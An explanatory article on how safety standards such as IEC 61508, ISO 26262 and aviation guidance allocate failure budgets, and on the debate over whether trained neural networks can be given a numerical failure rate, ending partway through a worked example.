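# Numerical failure budgets for neural networks in safety-critical systems

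## How safety standards divide a risk target among components

A failure budget is the share of a system's permitted rate of dangerous failure that engineers give to one component. Engineers use failure budgets in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment people rely on to prevent harm, such as a chemical reactor's shutdown system or a train's brakes. They first decide how often the whole system may fail dangerously. They then divide that rate among the sensors, computers, valves and other parts, and each supplier has to show that its part stays within its share.

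Some of those parts now contain neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. In cars and aircraft, they are usually used for perception, such as finding pedestrians or signs in camera images. Engineers disagree about whether a network can have a share of the failure budget. Ordinary software does not normally have one either. The main standards assign failure rates to hardware that breaks by chance and handle software differently.

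IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. Process plants, railways and machine builders have their own versions of it, and car makers use ISO 26262, which is also derived from it. Civil aviation has its own regulations and guidance, which developed separately.

### Choosing a tolerable frequency

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. For example, *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a worker's risk of a fatal accident at work in Great Britain as less than one in 100,000 a year. To set a safety target, engineers likewise choose a severity, such as one death, and the highest frequency at which they will accept it.

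That frequency depends partly on social values. IEC 61511-1, the version of the standard for process plants, defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society" (IEC, 2003). Regulators turn those values into bands of risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard industrial sites, describes an intolerable region, where the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and a broadly acceptable region, where following up-to-date good practice can be enough. Between them, a risk is tolerable only if the operator shows that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, put the upper boundary at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million. A person on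 a plant faces many hazards, so the target for any single hazard must be well below the limit for that person's total risk.

Aviation's best-known figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, came from dividing a risk target. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, the British authorities who certified Concorde wanted all catastrophic failure conditions together to have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Because checking every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, they assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under it, together with the qualitative rules, have proved acceptably safe in service, but it says the figure is not an accident-rate goal.

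### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have to turn the tolerable frequency of a harm into a requirement on a safety function, which is a specific protective task such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. For functions that sit idle until something goes wrong, they use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when the plant needs it. They count dangerous failures per hour for functions that act frequently or all the time, like the steering of a car. A manual from the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line between the two kinds of function at one demand a year.

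IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range on both measures.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

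The two columns agree at the dividing line of one demand a year. A function that fails dangerously once in a thousand demands and meets one demand a year has about 10⁻³ dangerous failures a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴, so the rate is about 10⁻⁷ an hour. The upper limits of SIL 3 are 10⁻³ per demand in one column and 10⁻⁷ per hour in the other.

An illustrative example, which describes no real plant, shows how the pieces connect. Suppose the pressure in a reactor vessel rises far enough to need an automatic shutdown once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If the shutdown fails, the vessel bursts and kills someone. The company will tolerate that outcome at 5×10⁻⁵ a year, once in 20,000 years. The permitted probability of failure on demand is the tolerable frequency divided by the demand rate:

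5×10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5×10⁻⁴

That lies in the SIL 3 range. Designers have to keep the number as well as the level, because each level covers a range of failure probabilities. A shutdown system that failed on 9 demands in 10,000 would also fall within SIL 3, but fatal accidents at the vessel would then occur 9×10⁻⁵ times a year, nearly twice the frequency the company accepts.

CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a technical report on machinery and process plants, also includes people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding harm among its parameters. If somebody is near the vessel only a tenth of the time, the permitted probability of failure rises to 5×10⁻³ and SIL 2 is enough. This calculation holds only if people's presence is independent of the rise in pressure. If operators walk over to the vessel because the pressure is rising, the company can't take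 credit for their usual absence.

### Dividing the number with a fault tree

The shutdown function in the example needs a pressure sensor, a logic unit (a small computer) that decides when to act, and an actuator, here a valve that closes. Suppose the designers give 35 percent of the permitted 5×10⁻⁴ to the sensor, 15 percent to the logic unit and 50 percent to the valve. The valve gets the largest share because it has moving parts that can stick after years of standing still.

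| Component | Share | Permitted probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 35% | 1.75×10⁻⁴ |
| Logic unit | 15% | 0.75×10⁻⁴ |
| Actuator | 50% | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Whole function | 100% | 5×10⁻⁴ |

To check such a split engineers draw a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top, "the shutdown fails when needed", and below it the events that could cause it, joined by gates. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below is enough. For independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the exact result is

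P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

and for small probabilities this is very nearly the plain sum p₁ + p₂ + …. In the example the exact figure differs from 5×10⁻⁴ by less than one part in 6,000. The sum is also a safe approximation, since it never understates the true probability, whether or not the events are independent.

An "and" gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen together, and if those events are independent, their probabilities multiply. If the designers fit two pressure sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown, the sensing fails only when both do. Each sensor could then fail on about 1.3 percent of demands and the pair would still meet its target of 1.75×10⁻⁴, because 0.0132 × 0.0132 is about 1.75×10⁻⁴. This calculation is easy to misuse. If one cause can disable both sensors, such as the same blocked pipe, multiplying may greatly underestimate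 the chance that both fail. The IEC standard for process plants requires designers to assess such common causes.

Railway engineers apply the product rule to a chain of barriers. *A Safety Allocation Methodology for a New Train Development* (Cozzarin, Guesdon and Roland, 2016) describes how the train maker Alstom divides the hourly rate of an initial fault by a "risk reduction factor" for each independent barrier between the fault and the accident. The factor is the inverse of the barrier's probability of failure on demand. For example, if a fault occurs 10⁻⁵ times an hour and the two barriers behind it have factors of 1,000 and 10, the accident occurs 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Under this method, if engineers cannot confirm that the functions are independent, they give each one the level that the overall function needs.

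The fault tree also has to account for how long a failure can go unnoticed, because a second failure may occur in the meantime. The FAA gives an example with two failures that would together be catastrophic. One occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and has 2.5 hours in which to occur, a probability of 2.5×10⁻⁷. The other occurs at 4×10⁻⁶ per hour and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, a probability of 4×10⁻³. The combined probability is only 10⁻⁹, but the pair still fails the FAA's rules, which cap the probability of a hidden failure in such a pair at one in a thousand to limit how much of its life a design spends one failure away from catastrophe.

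### Random and systematic failure

This arithmetic assumes random hardware failures, such as those caused by corroded valve stems or dried-out capacitors. Nobody can predict which valve will stick next year, but a manufacturer with ten thousand valves in service can estimate a failure rate by counting how many have stuck. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ per hour and technicians test the valve every T hours, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, because a failure goes undiscovered for half the interval on average. With a yearly test, the actuator's share of 2.5×10⁻⁴ allows about 5.7×10⁻⁸ hidden dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 2,000 years of service. Testing twice a year would allow double that rate.

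Suppose the valve is sound but the program in the logic unit mishandles pressure readings above a certain value. The shutdown then fails whenever the pressure exceeds that value, in every plant that runs the program, yet the program passes every test at lower pressures. Replacing the computer with an identical one does not fix the problem. This is a systematic failure, which the IEC defines as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and removable only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. Engineers can reproduce a systematic failure by recreating its cause, but they cannot do this with a failure due to corrosion.

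Systematic failures can also occur in hardware, through a wrong specification or a bad installation. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out and every failure traces back to somebody's error. According to the same IEC standard, the integrity of a safety function against systematic failures "cannot usually be quantified". Software has no independently ageing copies whose failures could be counted, and how often a bug causes a failure depends on how often its triggering conditions arise. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone can defend a failure rate for software.

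The standards deal with this by giving a safety integrity level two meanings. A SIL 3 function has a numerical target for random hardware failures, and its developers must also follow SIL 3 methods, which prescribe how strictly they specify, design, review and test. The logic unit's 0.75×10⁻⁴ in the example therefore covers only the electronics. The program inside is developed by SIL 3 methods but gets no share of the 5×10⁻⁴, so it counts, in effect, as zero in the fault tree. The working judgement is that a program developed with enough rigour may still contain errors, but that they are rare enough to leave out of the sum. The standards contain no formula that converts rigour into a probability. The revision of the general standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists among its changes a clarification that the level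 a function requires is distinct from the "systematic capability" that the developers have achieved.

Engineers can go wrong when they mix the two meanings. The calculated rate of a dangerous double failure falls if equipment detects the first fault sooner, so a designer can shorten the assumed detection time until a very low level seems sufficient. Two redundant functions of the lowest level might then reach a calculated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour. Cozzarin and colleagues reject this approach because detecting broken hardware faster does nothing about a design error. They also object to giving a "Software SIL" to code with no defined safety function. Code reduces risk only as part of a chain from sensor to actuator, and the level belongs to that chain.

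IEC's rules for process plants limit the reliability that engineers can claim for equipment that wasn't developed to a safety standard. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system, including its software, fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is just outside SIL 1. If they use such a system as a protective layer, they must credit it with a risk reduction factor of less than 10. Both limits apply however well the equipment has performed.

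### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 does not start from a tolerable frequency of death. Analysts grade each hazardous event, such as a total loss of braking at speed, for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. An event graded zero on any scale falls outside the scheme. For the rest, the standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three grades. A total of 10, the maximum, gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with lower totals need only ordinary quality management (QM).

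Adding grades works because they are roughly logarithmic. E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of operating time, E3 between a hundredth and a tenth, and E2 less than a hundredth. Each grade down is therefore about a tenfold reduction, so adding grades amounts to multiplying probabilities. CENELEC derives the scoring charts for machinery in the same way, by taking logarithms of the risk parameters and rounding them to scores. The table still incorporates a tolerable frequency, though users do not see it.

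| Level | Target for random hardware failures, per hour | Permitted splits between two independent elements |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | none | A + QM |

The hourly targets in the table apply to random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal, the top-level requirement for a given hazard. Software has no such target, so its developers instead follow methods that grow stricter from A to D.

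The last column shows what ISO 26262 calls decomposition. If two sufficiently independent elements can each meet a safety requirement alone, developers may build each to a lower level. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means an element built to level B as one of a pair that together meets a level D requirement. The pattern resembles the product rule. IEC has a similar provision for process plants, where a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together can meet SIL 3. The limits on their failure probabilities, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, multiply to the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻³.

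In ISO 26262, decomposition divides only the rigour of development and leaves the hourly hardware target unchanged. Two elements at B(D) must together keep random hardware failures below level D's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the split gives neither of them an error rate for its software. The most extreme option, D + QM, allows one element to come from ordinary quality-controlled development, provided that its independent partner carries the full level. A system can then include a component that could never reach level D by itself.

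### Aircraft

Aviation engineers classify failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The FAA gives a probability range for each class, and the table below lists the upper end of each range as an average per flight hour. The last column shows the development assurance level that industry guidelines normally assign to each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability, on the order of | Assurance level |
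|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The probabilities apply to failures that statistics can describe, but the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. Even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the condition can occur.

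The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all the states that such a system could enter. The applicant then relies on development assurance, which consists of planned activities that find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), by a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, explains how development assurance fits together with numerical probability targets. A more severe failure condition brings a smaller permitted probability, which engineers allocate down to the hardware, and a stricter assurance level, which applies to both hardware design and software. Failure probabilities are deliberately left out of the software guidelines.

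Like the software, the crew has no failure rate in the calculation, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew or maintenance errors. Instead, the applicant shows that the crew will recognise a warning and has a reasonable chance of acting on it in time, and then assumes in the analysis that the crew does so. The calculation therefore already omits failure rates for two of the most important contributors to a flight.

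### What a trained network changes

By these definitions a neural network looks like any other software. Once training has ended and the network no longer changes, it is deterministic. As Pai points out, the same image always produces the same answer, so an error on an image will recur whenever that exact image does. Every copy of the network makes the same error, and replacing the processor does not fix it. Such an error is a systematic failure, which would conventionally be handled with an assurance level, without a numerical target.

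Developers of conventional software treat a wrong output as a defect, whereas developers of a neural network know before release that it will be wrong on some inputs within its intended conditions of use. When a conventional program departs from its specification, a programmer can usually trace the cause and correct it. Nobody can write a specification of which arrangements of pixels show a runway sign, so developers use a collection of labelled images instead. The true relation between image and answer is, in Pai's account, usually unknown. The network has to generalise from its training images to new ones, and it does so imperfectly. Its developers cannot list the inputs it will get wrong, and retraining to correct one error may introduce others.

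Developers of neural networks do measure how often a network is wrong. A detector that misses two signs in a hundred on fresh test images is described as having a 2 percent miss rate, whereas a conventional program that failed as often would be sent back for repair. A trained network's failures are thus systematic in origin, but they also have a measured frequency, which conventional software usually lacks. That frequency is meaningful only for a particular mix of inputs, and a miss rate per image is very different from a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Even so, leaving the network's errors out of the fault tree is much harder to justify than leaving out the bugs of a carefully written program, because the network is known to make errors.

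Standards bodies have begun to respond in different ways. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both an assurance level and a numerical safety objective for components that contain a trained model. The IEC's committee has been more cautious in the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not yet published it. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

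The draft scope of that edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, uses three classes of AI software from an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Class I is software that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can name the properties the software needs and methods for achieving them. For class III, they cannot. The draft applies to class I, and to class II in combination with further requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Class III algorithms are outside the draft's scope, but a note says that safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class,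 so a processor could have a SIL and a failure rate even if the class III network running on it had neither.

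## The case against giving learned software a failure rate

Some safety engineers would treat a neural network as the standards already treat other software, with a required level of rigour and no failure rate. They argue that its errors are not random events, even though its developers can measure how often it is wrong. The disagreement reached aviation when SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, began drafting joint guidance on machine learning. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) asked engineers on the System Safety mailing list whether a trained model has failure modes and a failure rate. He wrote that the topic was already controversial and that opinion was splitting as it had over conventional software. He also thought that Europe's aviation regulator had contradicted itself by accepting failure rates for trained models while denying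 that software has any.

### Defects and events

A failure rate for valves measures how often working valves break, but a software defect is present from the start. Suppose a network that finds pedestrians in camera images misses anyone under an open umbrella. A car may first encounter a pedestrian with an umbrella in its first week or its fifth year, but either way the network will not have deteriorated since the car left the factory.

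Bertrand Ricque, a safety standards expert at the French aerospace company Safran, made this point on the mailing list in June 2023, calling a trained network "stupid software logic" because it is deterministic. *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (Tockey, 2023) reproduces the thread. Nick Tudor, a British software consultant, had argued similarly on the list in 2015 that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that a messy environment does not make its execution random.

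Even if the defect stays the same, the measured failure rate depends on where the car drives. Suppose a network misses every pedestrian carrying an open umbrella and detects all others. If one pedestrian in a thousand carries an open umbrella in a dry city and one in five does in a rainy one, the network misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians in the dry city and 20 percent in the rainy one. The rate differs 200-fold with no change to the network's weights (the numbers set by training), so neither figure on a supplier's data sheet would describe the network alone.

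Daniels and Tudor (2022) make the fullest case for this view in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They quote the statement in DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Their main objection is to the assumption in many software reliability models that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs, as if each run were a toss of the same coin. They describe a program that adds one to a counter on each run, using a counter that cannot hold a number above 65,535. The program runs correctly 65,535 times and its testers grow very confident, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. Another example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. Somebody who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours of faultless operation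 by 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day.

The example of the counter is weaker for many neural networks than for ordinary software, because it depends on the program carrying something over from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin model may suit a program with no memory, such as a simple interlock. A network with frozen weights that classifies one image at a time has no memory either, although the tracking software that processes its output usually does. The leap-year example applies better to neural networks, because streets change too, and a network that performed well for four years may meet a new kind of scooter in the fifth.

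Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, gave the main reply to Tudor in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015). Littlewood agrees that software failures are systematic, but argues that they arrive at random, even in a deterministic program, because nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that a deterministic program cannot have a failure rate. The umbrella network still has different rates in the dry city and the rainy one, so any figure has to come with a description of the place. An opponent can accept all of this and still object to writing the figure into a budget.

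### What an allowance permits

Suppose the car maker allows the network to miss one pedestrian in a thousand. In the dry city it meets that target exactly, but it misses every pedestrian with an umbrella and no one else. The risk looks small only because it is averaged over all pedestrians. The developers may know this, but the budget gives them no reason to fix it.

Engineers who regard every error as a defect would instead correct each one and look for others nearby, because software defects tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical library in which about 80 percent of the components had no known defects, so a defect in one component is a sign of more there. After the umbrella misses, such engineers would also check parasols and large hats. A team working to a failure budget can simply count the same misses against its allowance.

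A measured rate can even discourage repairs. Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, and that any change restarts the count of failure-free hours unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. A team with a year of good results could therefore lose that evidence by correcting a known error. The problem is worse for a neural network because retraining may alter every weight, which makes it hard to argue that the old results still apply.

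Some standards prevent this bargaining by fixing the figure in advance. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, manufacturers assume a failure probability of 1 when they grade software by the harm it could cause, and then consider what protection exists outside it. In an IEC 61508 fault tree, properly developed software in effect has a failure probability of zero. Neither convention lets a supplier claim that a program fails once in ten thousand demands. Daniels and Tudor remark that a reliability of "either a '1' or a '0'" tends not to satisfy mechanical engineers who want a figure for their calculations.

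The rule that every error is a defect to remove would, if applied strictly, exclude any network that interprets camera images, since they all make errors. Conventional avionics software doesn't meet that standard either. It can enter service with known defects after the developers assess what each one could do and record it in an open problem report. With a network, the developers may know how many errors it makes, such as two misses in a hundred, but not what causes them.

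The objection is therefore strongest when errors follow a known pattern. A budget could answer much of it by covering only errors with no known pattern, while developers corrected every pattern they found or kept the system out of the conditions that trigger it. That would need a separate rule, because a fault tree treats a rate of one in a thousand the same way whatever the cause.

### Test scores in place of understanding

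A different objection is that a network has a failure rate, but probably no one can know it well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, revised in June 2025, describe how engineers come to trust critical systems. They accept the use of numbers, and by assurance they mean good reasons to believe that a system will cause harm very rarely, for example no more than once in a million demands. They are concerned with where those reasons come from.

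Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest failure-rate targets, because the tests would take too long. Engineers therefore also examine the design. They work out what the system must do to be safe, show that the specification achieves it and that the program follows the specification, and check that anything else in the program does no harm. This gives them confidence that the program contains few faults or none. A feasible amount of testing without failures then supports a much stronger conclusion than it would if they knew nothing about the system.

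Bloomfield and Rushby believe that this examination is infeasible for most neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why the network will behave safely. Developers hope that a network which handles its training examples correctly will also handle similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this, and it is unclear what counts as similar. Researchers have altered images in ways that people cannot see but that make a network give a completely different answer. Researchers have also made some progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this is still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

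Engineers also lose one of their usual checks on the tests themselves. For conventional software, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. Any code left over points to a missing test or to code with no purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that this check fails for neural networks because every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test image can give 100 percent coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace and want to see machine learning certified, which makes their account of the difficulty more persuasive.

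Ricque's objection was starker. He wrote that present safety practice relies either on a complete list of the system states that lead to a loss, with each kept improbable enough, or on a human who can overrule the machine. He argued that any training set covers a zero share of the situations on a road, because the set is finite and the situations are practically infinite. This argument is overstated, since ordinary programs also run on far more inputs than anyone tests, and a network can correctly classify images that were not in its training set. Ricque was still willing to judge networks by their error rates. He had seen no error rate in automotive use better than about 3.3×10⁻³, and he suggested waiting for rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ on test data before discussing whether they were acceptable.

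A test score can miss a serious danger, as a fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018 shows. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, as one sensor system took priority over another. Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A test that measured only whether the sensors had detected something would have given the car a good score for most of those seconds. An engineer could have seen the danger only by knowing how the tracking software would treat a change of label.

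The argument is strongest where the permitted failure rate is very small. Bloomfield and Rushby associate strong assurance with rates around 10⁻⁹, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and weak assurance with 10⁻³. They accept that for less critical systems, statistical testing and operating experience can make up much of the assurance case if some analysis supports them. They would rather place little trust in the network and surround it with simpler equipment that engineers can understand. Their position therefore allows a network to have a large, well-tested failure probability, but counts against giving one a tiny share of a catastrophic-failure budget.

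Daniels and Tudor cite the safety record of airborne software as evidence that rigorous development works without a numerical failure rate. Investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software developed to DO-178B or its successor failing to implement its requirements, after nearly thirty years of such software and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, sells a tool for the mathematical checking of software that the paper recommends, but the safety record does not depend on that.

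The record may apply only partly to neural networks. In several accidents the software did exactly what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong. For example, when an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the software first required weight on both main landing gear legs. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the main weakness. Developers use neural networks largely for tasks whose requirements nobody can write down in full, such as recognising a pedestrian, and the conventional method is weakest for those tasks.

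### The entry in IEC 61508

Opponents can also cite the general safety standard, IEC 61508. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that a table in IEC 61508-3, the part on software, lists "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. This appears to advise against neural networks in all but the least demanding safety functions.

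Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry more narrowly, as concerning AI that corrects faults in a control system while it is running. The next row of the table gives the same marking to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. Both techniques would make the system's behaviour hard to predict. A network that performs the intended function from the start is part of the design, not a reaction to a fault.

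The standard's explanation supports Braband and Schäbe. It describes AI whose rules developers might derive directly from the specification and check against it. That description fits the rule-based expert systems of an earlier period better than a network trained on images, which it does not fit. The entry is therefore weak evidence against giving a network a failure rate, and Braband and Schäbe go on to argue for giving one. The draft third edition, with its three classes of AI software, deals with trained models much more directly.

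### The draft aviation standard

The clearest official statement of the view that software is either right or wrong comes from the committee whose work prompted Pai's question. In August 2025 its members presented their draft, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, at an FAA meeting. According to the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a deployed model counts as software and is either "correct and qualified", even if it has open problem reports, or incorrect and not qualified. The processors, sensors and memory that support it count as hardware, which fails at random. Existing standards divide hardware and software the same way.

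The first issue of the committee's document covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. For airborne use, the document goes no higher than development assurance level C, the usual level for major failure conditions, so applicants cannot use it if the hazard assessment requires level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for those two levels.

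The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's web page for the working group, WG-114, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The slide that divides models into correct and incorrect also describes the approach as performance-based, because it treats safety in machine learning as synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These two statements seem to conflict at first, because if an error is a defect that makes software incorrect, there should be no errors to accept.

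They are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. Suppose the requirement is to detect at least 98 percent of signs on an agreed set of test images. A model that detects 98.5 percent is correct and one that detects 97 percent is not, so the verdict is still yes or no even though it depends on a percentage. This reading moves the failure rate from the description of the software into the requirement, and somebody still has to choose the 98 percent.

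The FAA wants to see more of those numbers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for a model's expected error, a statistical measure, and for confidence in its output, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. A model could meet all these requirements and be judged "correct" while missing 15 signs in every thousand, and the engineers responsible for the rest of the aircraft would still have to decide what happens when it misses one.

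## The case for giving a neural network part of the failure budget

To include a network's misses in a fault tree, engineers need the probability of a miss. In his reply to Tudor, Littlewood attributed the randomness to the inputs and not to the program, which suggests a way to define that probability.

### Defining the failure probability

Imagine a list of every input that a network could receive in use, each marked right or wrong according to the network's answer. Once training ends, the marks never change. The operational profile gives each input a probability of occurring. The network's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs marked wrong:

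p = Σ Q(x) w(x)

Q(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. A fair die with one red face lands red one time in six, but loading the die can change how often red comes up without changing the paint. Similarly, the failure probability p depends on both which inputs the network gets wrong, given by w, and how often its environment produces them, given by Q.

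Nobody can write out the full list, so engineers estimate p from samples. They can also measure the miss rate in each condition and weight each result by how common that condition is. The figures below are invented to show the method for a pedestrian detector in two cities.

| Conditions | Miss rate | Share of pedestrians, city A | Share of pedestrians, city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 80% |
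| Dusk | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Failure probability | | 0.28% | 1.18% |

In city A, one pedestrian in a hundred is encountered in heavy rain, but these pedestrians make up more than a third of those the network misses. The same network fails about four times as often in city B.

Hardware shares this dependence on place, which opponents of failure rates treat as a flaw. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, compare it to electronic parts that have different failure probabilities at different temperatures. A supplier could likewise publish miss rates by condition, and each car maker could weight them by how often its cars meet each condition. The comparison is limited because temperature is a single measurable quantity, while a table of driving conditions covers only those that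 somebody thought to include. If pedestrians in city B carry more umbrellas than those in the test images, the 10 percent miss rate for heavy rain may be wrong there.

Engineers also have to decide which errors to count. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian may still brake in time, but it may not if it mistakes the cyclist for a shadow. The figure for the fault tree should therefore cover only errors that could be dangerous.

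Kaindl and Kramer would put a cautious estimate of the error into the hazard calculation. They start from the error measured on the training data and add a margin for the network doing worse on new inputs. Learning theory supplies such margins in the form of a generalisation bound, which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + margin

The margin depends on the kind of model, the training data and the chosen δ. If a network gets 0.5 percent of its training images wrong and the margin is 1.5 percentage points, engineers use 2 percent as the upper bound on its error rate. They add the chance that the computer running the network breaks down, and check whether the resulting hazard rate is tolerable. If the bound is too high, the developers add training data and repeat the process.

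When Kaindl and Kramer wrote, the available bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors, so a network that performed well could have failed the calculation. They also acknowledge a statistical weakness in their loop. Bounds of this kind assume that the training data and the inputs in use come from the same distribution, and developers may break that assumption by adding hand-picked difficult cases. They still argue that their method could offer more than current practice does for conventional car software, because ISO 26262 does not require an estimate of how often that software fails.

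### Splitting the budget for random failures

Braband and Schäbe take the network's share directly from the budget for random dangerous failures. They begin with the hazard analysis, which treats a control system as a closed box. If a failure of the box could kill someone, the box needs the same safety integrity level whether it contains conventional code or a neural network. The two cases differ in how engineers show that the box meets that level.

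Braband and Schäbe view machine learning as a form of statistics, comparable to fitting a line through points on a graph. The fitted line depends on which points happened to be in the sample, and decisions based on it will sometimes be wrong. They think a learned algorithm can be predictable only in a statistical sense, so they count its errors along with the random failures.

They attribute those failures to "random behavior of the software itself", the claim that Tudor rejects. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. But the failure budget can apply even if the software isn't random, as long as its inputs are unpredictable.

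Braband and Schäbe's worked example is a SIL 1 function, which may fail on no more than one demand in ten. They divide the permitted 0.1 equally, with 0.05 for hardware failures and 0.05 for the algorithm. They then divide the algorithm's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The term α is the probability of a dangerous wrong answer, and γ allows for having learned from a limited sample. They show where both come from using a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of each class follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Those of left objects have mean m and standard deviation σ, and those of right objects are usually higher. The device calls an object left if its measurement is at or below a threshold z, and right otherwise.

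If the dangerous mistake is to call a left object right, its probability is the part of the left objects' bell curve that lies above the threshold:

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

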